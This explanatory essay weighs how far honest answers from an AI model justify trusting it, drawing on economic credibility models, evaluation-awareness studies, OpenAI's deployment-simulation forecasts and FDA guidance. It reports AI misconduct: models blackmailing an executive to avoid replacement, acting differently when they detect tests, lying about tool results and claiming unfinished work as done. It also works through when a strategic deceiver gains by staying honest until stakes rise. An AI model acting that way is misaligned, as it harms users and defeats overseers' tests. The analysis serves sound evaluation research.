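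*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) names three requirements for drawing conclusions about real use from a test: enough samples, inputs that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the questions tested. Sample-size arithmetic addresses only the first. Suppose a model gives false answers 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises the test, it has a 61% chance of passing 99 checks without an error, which would certify its rate of false answers as below 3%. Checking thousands more answers under the same conditions would estimate the 0.5% rate more precisely but would not reveal the 10% rate.

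## What honesty on small matters proves about large ones

Users mostly learn how a model behaves from low-stakes questions, then have to decide whether to trust it on high-stakes ones. Economists have studied the same problem with human advisers. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person who has to decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives.

### A friend or an enemy

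The adviser in Sobel's model is either a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Before each decision, the adviser learns the facts and reports them, truthfully or not. The receiver decides, then finds out whether the report was true. Some decisions matter more than others. Only an enemy lies, so a single lie reveals that the adviser is an enemy. An enemy therefore has to choose between doing harm now and keeping the receiver's trust for later.

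An example with two decisions shows when an enemy adviser gains by waiting to lie. In each decision, the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the receiver hears the adviser's report and picks a number from 0 to 1. The receiver loses the stakes multiplied by the squared distance between that number and the truth, and an enemy wants this loss to be as large as possible. A receiver who fully believes a lie loses all the stakes. One who sees a 10% chance of a lie moves a tenth of the way towards the other answer, and so loses 0.9², or 81%, of the stakes if the report is a lie. One who knows the adviser is an enemy ignores the report, picks ½ and loses 25%.

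Suppose the receiver starts with a 10% suspicion that the adviser is an enemy, and the second decision matters *x* times as much as the first. An enemy that tells the truth and then lies does 0.81*x* of harm. One that lies at once, to a receiver who expected the truth, does 1 + 0.25*x*. Waiting is better when

0.81*x* > 1 + 0.25*x*,

which means that *x* is more than about 1.79. If *x* is below about 1.07, an enemy lies at once. In between, it has to be unpredictable. If the receiver were sure of a true first report, a lie would do too much damage to pass up. If the receiver were sure that an enemy would lie first, a true report would pass for proof of friendship and win complete trust for the second decision.

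| Importance of the second decision relative to the first | What an enemy does first | Probability of an enemy after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.07 | Lies | 0% |
| 1.39 | Lies half the time | 5.3% |
| More than 1.79 | Tells the truth | 10% |

A true report is evidence that the source is a friend only to the extent that an enemy would have lied. Early honesty proves less the more the stakes rise between the early questions and the late one. By the same arithmetic, an enemy would answer as many as 2,200 ten-dollar questions truthfully to be believed on one $10,000 question.

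Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a game in which each sender made 20 reports to the same receiver, and the fifth counted for five times as much as any other. A fifth of the senders were computers that always told the truth, and the human senders earned more when they misled the receiver. In the main version, about 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth report. That was twice the share predicted by standard theory, in which receivers expect the trick. Receivers learned after every report whether it had been true, but after four true ones, most were no more careful about the fifth. The tactic earned senders more than the alternatives. When the researchers told receivers what the senders stood to gain, the tactic's advantage largely disappeared after the first two rounds of play.

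### Working out the probability

The same reasoning applies to longer records. Take the odds that the adviser is dishonest and multiply them, for every answer that the user has checked and found honest, by the chance that a dishonest adviser would have answered honestly too. If a dishonest adviser lies on a share *ℓ* of questions of that kind, then after *n* honest answers

new odds = old odds × (1 − *ℓ*)^*n*.

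A 10% suspicion is odds of 1 to 9. The table applies the formula to two suspected advisers, one that lies only when the stakes are high and one that lies at the same rate on everything.

| The suspicion | Checked answers, all honest | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in 10% of high-stakes cases and never otherwise | 1,000 with low stakes | 10% | 10% |
| Lies in 10% of high-stakes cases and never otherwise | 30 with high stakes | 10% | 0.5% |
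| Lies in 5% of all cases | 100 of any kind | 10% | 0.07% |

The thousand honest answers on small matters don't help distinguish an honest adviser from the suspected one, because both were certain to give them (*ℓ* is zero). Thirty honest answers on large matters are much stronger evidence, since an adviser that lies a tenth of the time on such matters has only a 4% chance of answering 30 questions without a lie. People seem to carry trust from one task to another to some extent, which is correct reasoning about an adviser that lies on small and large matters alike, but not about one that lies only on large ones.

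The 0.5% figure depends on what the user assumed at the start. If the user's initial suspicion had been 50% instead of 10%, the same 30 answers would have lowered it to 4%. If the suspicion had been 10% but the suspected adviser lied in only 1% of high-stakes cases, the answers would have lowered it only to 7.6%, although such an adviser would also do less harm. Certifying an error rate below 3% requires no such assumptions, which is partly why it takes so many more checks: 99, all error-free.

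Honest mistakes weaken the inference as well. In Sobel's model a false report proves bad intent, but a language model can be wrong about a tax rule without lying. Suppose an honest model gets 2% of high-stakes questions wrong and a dishonest one gives false answers to 12%. If the initial probability that a model is dishonest is 10%, thirty true answers reduce it to about 0.4%. With one false answer among the 30, the probability is 2.9%, and with two it is 16%.

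The user may also not know how high the stakes have to be before the adviser lies. Suppose the 10% suspicion is split equally among four possible thresholds at or above which the adviser always lies: $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. One honest answer to a $10,000 question rules out the first two and cuts the suspicion to 5.3%. Another hundred honest answers at $10,000 or less would not reduce it further.

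*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) derives a similar pattern for a party that would stop behaving well once it no longer benefited. The stakes change randomly and publicly, and the temptation comes when they are *low*, because a good reputation is then worth less. An oil company, for example, might keep up its environmental programmes while oil prices are high and cut them when prices collapse. Keeping them when prices are high proves nothing, since even an uncommitted company would do so. The company's reputation depends only on the worst conditions in which it has kept the programmes, so it improves only when the company keeps them through a new low. For an AI model that lies when stakes are high, the equivalent of those conditions is the most tempting question it has answered honestly.

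### What a long good record can hide

A strong reputation can make lying attractive. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study an institution that makes regular announcements, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. Once its reputation is very good, the agency gains little by improving it further. In the agency's best equilibrium, it then lies whenever the truth would not get people to act, and they believe it. Their belief is reasonable because they still think the agency is very likely to be of the more reliable kind. At lower levels of reputation the agency mixes truth and lies, and with rare exceptions a better reputation goes with a lower chance of telling the truth.

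*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies sellers who can erase bad entries from their records. It shows that as a seller's clean record gets longer, its reputation rises, but an opportunistic seller becomes less likely to supply high quality and more eager to erase any failure. A user should therefore give more weight to a record of checks kept by someone outside the AI company than to a list of successes the company published.

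Even an adviser with good motives may not be honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but fears looking biased. If the truth is also what a biased adviser would say, she has a reason to lie. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. A decision maker who rewards advisers for sounding impartial can therefore make well-meaning ones less honest.

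### Stakes that grow with trust

In Sobel's model the stakes come from outside. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, let one of the parties choose them, and the doubt is about the receiver. A manufacturer knows the state of demand and recommends a price to a retailer, who may prefer a different one. The manufacturer will share what it knows only if it expects the retailer to use the information well. Either side can set the stakes, the manufacturer by choosing how much to deliver or the retailer by choosing how much to order. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides is to start with small stakes and increase them over time.

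In the two-period case, the truth is again 0 or 1, and a biased retailer's preferred action is *b* above it. By behaving well in the first period, the retailer gives up *b*² times that period's stakes. If it misbehaves, it loses the manufacturer's information in the second period, which is worth a quarter of that period's stakes. The two losses are equal when the second period's stakes are 4*b*² times the first's, or four times if *b* is 1 and sixteen times if *b* is 2.

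At that ratio, a biased retailer gains equally from behaving well and misbehaving, and in equilibrium it sometimes misbehaves, so good behaviour is some evidence that a retailer is unbiased. If *b* is 1 and the manufacturer thinks there is a 70% chance of bias, a biased retailer misbehaves 57% of the time in the first period. After seeing good behaviour, the manufacturer lowers its estimate of the chance of bias to 50%, which is just low enough for it to keep telling the truth. The closest match among AI products is probably an agent to which a user gives information and a growing budget, because the user also worries about what the agent will do with the information.

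*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) uses "honesty" to mean keeping one's word about a future action, not reporting facts correctly. In the paper's model, a firm privately learns its costs, announces whether it will supply high or low quality, and then supplies one or the other. Each customer buys once and can see only whether the firm kept its earlier promises. An honest firm chooses its promises freely but always keeps them.

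Such a firm can still fail to earn any trust. If customers believe that a firm promising high quality is probably a cheat, an honest firm will avoid making that promise, and customers will never see evidence against their belief. Fudenberg and his co-authors show that a little uncertainty about what the firm is *able* to do prevents this. For example, an occasional inspection may force the firm to supply high quality, so that honest firms sometimes have to promise it and the promise is no longer a sign of cheating. Suppose costs are low half the time, and that in 1% of periods the firm can supply only high quality and in another 1% only low. A very patient firm can then count on an average payoff of at least 0.46, close to the 0.5 it would get if it could commit in advance. If it could choose freely in every period, it might get nothing. This result is more relevant to an AI agent's promise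 to ask before sending an email than to a chatbot's answer about a medicine dose.

The models differ in what they assume about the party under suspicion and about the checks on it.

| Model | Party under suspicion | Patience | What others learn afterwards | Who sets the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | Adviser | Weighs harm now against chances to mislead later | Whether each report was true | Neither party |
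| Atakan and colleagues | Receiver of the advice | Weighs each period by its stakes | What the receiver did | Adviser or receiver |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Firm making promises | Very patient, with one-time customers | Whether the firm kept its word | Neither party; costs vary at random and only the firm sees them |
| Gryglewicz and Kolb | Firm or other agent | Values the future, to any degree | Every action | Chance, in full view |

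All of them assume that people discover misbehaviour soon after it happens. Users of a language model seldom get such feedback, so unless they check answers themselves, they have no record to infer anything from.

### An adviser without a plan

These models also assume a party that looks ahead, and a language model may not. It may not remember what it told the user last week, and it may have nothing to gain from the user's trust next month. The models are still relevant, but only some of their lessons apply to language models.

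The same calculation for honest answers applies whether the cause is a scheme, a store's instructions or a side effect of training, because it uses only the probability that behaviour depends on stakes and the rate of lying when it does. It also applies when behaviour depends on the subject. DeepSeek-R1's answers about cookery prove nothing about its answers on Tibet, even if it has no plan to deceive.

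Sobel's prediction about *when* lying begins does not carry over to a model without a plan. An enemy waits until the stakes are large compared with what it could still gain later. A model without a plan misreports a subject as soon as someone asks about it, even in the first message. In DoubleBind, some models became less likely to favour honesty as the dollar cost rose, although each scenario stood alone and the model had no reputation to exploit. A user therefore has no reason to trust such a model more early on, when an enemy would still be behaving well, or less as the relationship goes on.

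Even if a model has no plan to deceive, the company behind it might. A store might let its chatbot answer honestly all year, then instruct it to hide defects during the December sales. The store would then be following the timing Sobel describes, and the chatbot's behaviour would change overnight. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without intending to deceive anyone, by replacing it with a new version, so the old version's record counts for less.

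In Sobel's model, the enemy gains whatever the receiver loses, so the stakes rise together for both. In ordinary use, a question often matters much more to the user than to the chatbot or its owner, as with the parent's question about a medicine dose. Thirty honest answers to questions of that kind would be weak evidence that a chatbot admits faults in its owner's products. A model can also be less honest when it thinks little is at stake, as when Claude Mythos 5.1 went along with falsehoods partly because it judged them harmless. The checked answers therefore have to resemble the question at hand in whatever might tempt the speaker to be dishonest, as well as in how much is at stake for the receiver.

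Behaviour doesn't always depend on stakes. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) reports that almost half the contestants on a television game show cooperated with their opponent, even though cooperating could never win them more money, and that this didn't change as the prize rose from $200 to more than $10,000. The contestants were people playing once, in front of an audience, but the result is still a reason to treat the 10% in the example as an estimate that evidence could raise or lower.

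### Random checks, hidden stakes and small steps

Only questions that tempt the adviser to be dishonest are informative, so a user should check mostly those. The user should choose among them at random, because an adviser that can predict the checks can behave well just for them. If the user checks only answers that look suspicious, the results won't show how often convincing answers are false.

For an adviser that does plan, random checks are also a deterrent. Let *s* be the share of costly answers that the user checks before acting, *G* the adviser's gain from a lie that gets through, and *R* the value to it of the user's future trust. Lying pays if (1 − *s*)*G* is more than *sR*, so the user has to check at least

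*s* = *G*/(*G* + *R*).

If future trust is worth four times the gain from one lie, checking 20% of the answers is enough to deter a lie. On the last question of a relationship, *R* is zero because there is no future trust to lose, so only checking every answer will deter a lie. No rate of checking will deter a model that isn't acting on a plan, so checking it only measures how it behaves.

Checking only 20% of answers builds evidence slowly. The user in the earlier example had 50 costly questions, so a 20% rate would give ten checks. Ten honest answers would cut the 10% suspicion to 3.7%, compared with 0.5% after thirty. If the adviser does lie, an average of four lies will get through before a check catches one, at $10,000 each. It therefore makes sense to check nearly everything at first and less later. Lending works similarly. According to *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991), new borrowers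 go to banks, which monitor them, and may later use the record they built there to borrow directly from investors. But an adviser that can tell when the checks will stop can delay lying until then, so the rate should never fall to zero.

Low-stakes questions can test a model's honesty on high-stakes ones if the model can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose an adviser lies only when it thinks the stakes are high, and then 10% of the time. If it mistakes 5% of low-stakes questions for high-stakes ones, it will lie on 0.5% of low-stakes questions. A user who sees a 10% chance that the adviser is of this kind can lower that estimate to 0.07% after checking 1,000 low-stakes answers and finding them all honest. If the adviser never made such mistakes, the same answers would leave the estimate at 10%. A user can encourage these mistakes by writing low-stakes and high-stakes questions in the same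 style, or by mixing in old cases that looked important and whose outcome is already known. For example, an accountant could ask about last year's disputed tax return as though it were still open.

Hiding a question's stakes from a model doesn't always work as a test of its honesty. The stakes are often clear from the question itself, and leaving out details to hide them can make an honest answer worse. If the question comes from an old case, the model may also recognise it as a test.

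Raising the stakes in steps limits what the user can lose when a model first fails, whether or not the failure was planned. If the model has answered honestly at $100 and the next step is $300, a lie costs the user $300 rather than $10,000. Each step also tests the model at a level it hasn't yet passed, where a good answer counts most by Gryglewicz and Kolb's reasoning.

The size of the steps also matters against a planner. In the two-decision example, an enemy whom the receiver fully trusts does 1 + *x*/4 of harm by lying now and *x* by waiting for the next decision. Lying now is better for the enemy if *x* is below 4/3, so it has a reason to reveal itself early when stakes grow by less than a third at a time. Getting from $10 to $10,000 would take 25 such steps. Small steps work only because an exposed enemy still benefits when the receiver has to decide without advice. A store gains nothing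 more from customers who have left, so if it expects them to stay as long as they trust it, it will wait for the largest sale however small the steps are.

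## Predicting deception in real use from simulated deployments

A user with 50 high-stakes questions can't feasibly do the checks needed to certify a model on them. The company that runs the model has records of a huge number of real conversations, so it could measure how often the model deceives people. But there are no such records for a new model before its release, and developers have mostly judged new models by tests. In 2026, OpenAI published a way to predict a new model's behaviour by replaying conversations that people had with an older one.

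### Why a test score may not describe ordinary use

Testers often choose questions because they expect models to fail on them. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include results on difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. For example, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but 0.063% of its replies in real use contained disallowed harassment, a rate about 330 times lower.

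The same tests can also miss a problem. None of the four GPT-5 models in the study failed on the difficult prompts about extremism, yet the rate of disallowed extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

Tests can also miss behaviours, because a tester has to think of a behaviour before writing a test for it. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser tool to do a sum, then acted as though it had searched the web. OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour when it released the model.

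A test with representative questions and wide coverage can still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get something useful or to evaluate the model. Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

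These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, but a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The scores also partly reflect writing style, since every model rated real conversations as less test-like when a Claude model had written the replies.

Smaller open-weight models are worse at recognising tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training to follow instructions improved recognition more than size did. Much of the skill came from spotting exam formats. On prompts where real requests could look like benchmark questions and test questions could look casual, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

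Researchers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models as they read ordinary chats and prompts from MASK, the honesty test. In every model, they found a signal that separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. The models then answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times each. At least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no hint that it suspected a test, and at most 0.2% said so explicitly. The internal signal may partly reflect format, since MASK prompts differ from casual chats in many ways, but a model's failure to mention a test is still poor evidence that it believed the scenario was real.

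*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models almost never voiced suspicion of being tested in simulated workplace scenarios. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, researchers who examined Claude Mythos's internals found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning.

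### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that it can comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. In its experiment, models manage a fictional company's email and learn that an executive plans to replace them and is having an affair. The researchers set up the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

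| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not reported |

The model blackmailed the executive in about 59 of the 107 runs where it said the scenario was real and 21 of the 324 where it said it was being tested. If its statements reflected what it believed, tests of this kind would understate how badly it would behave in real use. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever led it to treat the scenario as real in some runs could also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions.

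Directly changing a model's awareness that it is being tested gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to elicit such behavior.

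Models don't always behave differently when they suspect a test. In one of the new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved covertly about as often when it said it might be in a test as when it didn't, though this comes from only 20 runs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

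Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 open models, sometimes adding a sentence about the setting. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements lowered compliance by almost the same amount. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by these statements (correlation −0.79). A model that recognises tests well therefore does not necessarily behave differently when tested.

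A simulated deployment could make a model look more or less honest than it is in real use. The model might be more truthful because it expects a grader, or less truthful because it thinks a false statement will mislead nobody. Testers can't correct the result without knowing which applies, so it helps to use material that the model can't tell from real use.

### How to replay a conversation with a new model

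The method that Williams and colleagues describe is called deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Draw random messages from recent conversations between users and an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to the user's message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
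4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details.

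When GPT-5.2 was asked to identify which transcripts were tests, it picked 5.1% of the simulated conversations, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues an older model's conversation. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remained detectable even after they regenerated the last nine messages. Neither study shows whether a new model would take that style as a sign of a test.

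### How accurate the forecasts were

The 60 forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three new releases. Their correlation with real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts equally for rare and common behaviours. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

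The correlation between forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, but reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Predicting *changes* is harder, but simulation usually got the direction of large ones right. Williams and colleagues could compare it with the tests built from difficult prompts for nine kinds of misbehaviour over the three releases, giving 27 comparisons. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were on extremism, where every model scored zero.

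This comparison doesn't measure honesty, because all nine behaviours are kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or graphic violence. OpenAI had no difficult-prompt results for the deceptive behaviours. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time. A developer also can't know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 comparisons the gap was narrower: simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

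### Rates of deception in real conversations

Seven of the tracked behaviours mislead the user in some way. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as true something its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
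| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast for lies about tools was the method's best result. The rate of these lies more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. A developer who saw that forecast could have worked on the problem before release. But for five of the seven behaviours, GPT-5.2's old rate was closer to the new model's actual rate than the forecast was. For statements that the model's own reasoning contradicted, which come nearest to lies as MASK defines them, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth.

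Together, the seven behaviours affected at most 1.1% of GPT-5.4's replies, and fewer if some replies showed more than one. This figure can't serve as the probability *p* in the checking rule because it leaves out honest mistakes. It may also leave out some lies, because the graders read the model's reasoning and can miss a lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured in real use wouldn't expose this error, since the same graders produced both numbers.

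### The failed test and the largest miss

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that simulation would estimate them more accurately than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The results didn't support this prediction. Simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66, with success defined as below 0.05). It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

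The scoring method gave most weight to common behaviours, so the result depended largely on deception. The gain on lies about tools almost exactly offset the loss on statements that contradicted the model's reasoning. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the rest.

A second registered prediction, that simulation would beat estimates based on the difficult prompts, fared better, with simulation ahead on 6 of 9 behaviours (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected two data errors that had favoured simulation after seeing the results, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation. They had also replaced their first forecasts with improved ones after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at its real rates.

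The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what people asked. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, which used different software from the live product. The researchers estimate that without this software difference, which they have since fixed, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools such as web search are harder to simulate because their results keep changing.

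This miss also weakens the case for the automatic search for new misbehaviour, because the search can't find behaviour that the simulation hardly produces. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was common.

OpenAI adds that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. This limit matters little to a single user if lies that rare are equally likely on every question, because the checking rule would then justify a $300 check only if a lie would cost more than $60 million. The limit matters much more if the lies are concentrated on a few subjects.

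### The conversations left out

The forecasts covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts, products other companies build with OpenAI's programming interface (API), and traffic from the coding tool Codex. They also excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

High-stakes uses may be concentrated in the conversations that the simulations left out. An accountant who wants a tax return checked will probably attach it, and a bank is more likely to use a business account than a personal one. A store's chatbot, set up with the store's instructions, would usually run through the API. Deception could be more or less common in these uses, and the published rates can't show which.

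The researchers began simulating coding work using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict, so a second model imitated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a third model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked those aids, the third chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. Customers' coding sessions may still differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

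OpenAI now uses simulation in its release process. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 showed more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.5 in pre-release simulations, including some lies to users, though the absolute rates were low.

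As OpenAI points out, laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. These forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help an outsider compare models, but people who agreed to make their chats public probably asked fewer sensitive questions.

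### What rates by subject and stakes would add

Even a perfect forecast of an average rate would leave a user with the problem from the example of the 1,000 questions. GPT-5.4 contradicted its own reasoning in 0.32% of replies. Suppose 1% of replies concern high-stakes questions about tax or medicine. The overall rate would be the same whether the model did this in 10% of those replies and 0.22% of the rest, or never did it in those replies. With the example's 3% threshold, a user who relied on the average would skip the check in both cases. That would be a serious mistake in the first case, where the rate on high-stakes questions is well above the threshold.

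An average rate can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions and changes in what people ask may each explain some of this. Rates by subject would help separate the two.

OpenAI already has enough conversations to calculate such rates. Its GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000, so a subject that made up 1% of them would have 7,000 graded replies. If the model contradicted its own reasoning in 10% of those replies, the graders should flag about 700, compared with about 23 at the average rate. The difference would still show with a tenth as many conversations, when they should flag about 70 replies compared with 2.

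The grader would also have to label each conversation's stakes, with one label for what the user could lose from a false answer and another for whether a true answer could hurt anyone, such as a seller. A developer could then report separately how often a model misleads patients about doses and shoppers about product faults.

To estimate *p* itself, the developer would also have to fact-check a random sample of replies in each question group. This would catch honest mistakes, along with lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

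## How institutions decide what evidence to require

A developer could fact-check thousands of a model's replies on every subject, but somebody has to decide whether to require this and what happens if the results are poor or missing. For AI in drug development, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed that the company using a model should show that the model is good enough for one stated purpose. Developers mostly judge their own evidence on whether a powerful general model might act against their wishes. Outside groups such as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then comment on that judgment.

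### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency had seen more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016, according to its announcement.

Nearly two years later, the guidance still seems to be a draft. The health department's website listed it as one in July 2026. By then the FDA had lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact for questions, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work. In November, the FDA (2026) still called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. Even a final version of the guidance would contain recommendations,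 not legal requirements.

The FDA defines credibility as trust, built up by collecting evidence, in how a model performs in a particular context of use. A company therefore never has to show that a model is trustworthy in general. It goes through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
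3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is credible in that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, including how likely the harm is. In the checking rule, consequence corresponds to the loss *L*, and influence to the chance that nothing else would catch the model's error. The company's plan has to establish the error rate *p*.

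### The same model in two uses

The FDA works through two hypothetical examples. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their lab results and other baseline data, and to send those participants home. The model's output would be the only basis for the decision, and a mistake could leave someone at home with a reaction that needs emergency treatment.

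Drug B is an injection that comes in vials holding several doses. An AI system photographs every vial and checks how full it is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch before the factory releases it, which makes the AI's influence low.

If the manufacturer stopped measuring samples and released vials on the AI's result alone, the AI's influence would become high, even though the software and its error rate would be the same. The FDA doesn't discuss this case, but its method would put the system in the same class as the model for Drug A.

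| Use | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| Drug B: AI checks every vial and staff measure a sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B without the sample | High | High | High |

Models with a higher risk rating need more evidence. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk one it may ask how the developers built and trained the model, where the data came from, and how well the model did on independent test data, such as records from a different trial or hospital system. The performance targets should also be stricter for high-risk models, though the FDA gives no figures and leaves them to discussion with each company.

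If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate the two together, because the model's accuracy alone doesn't show how people will use its advice.

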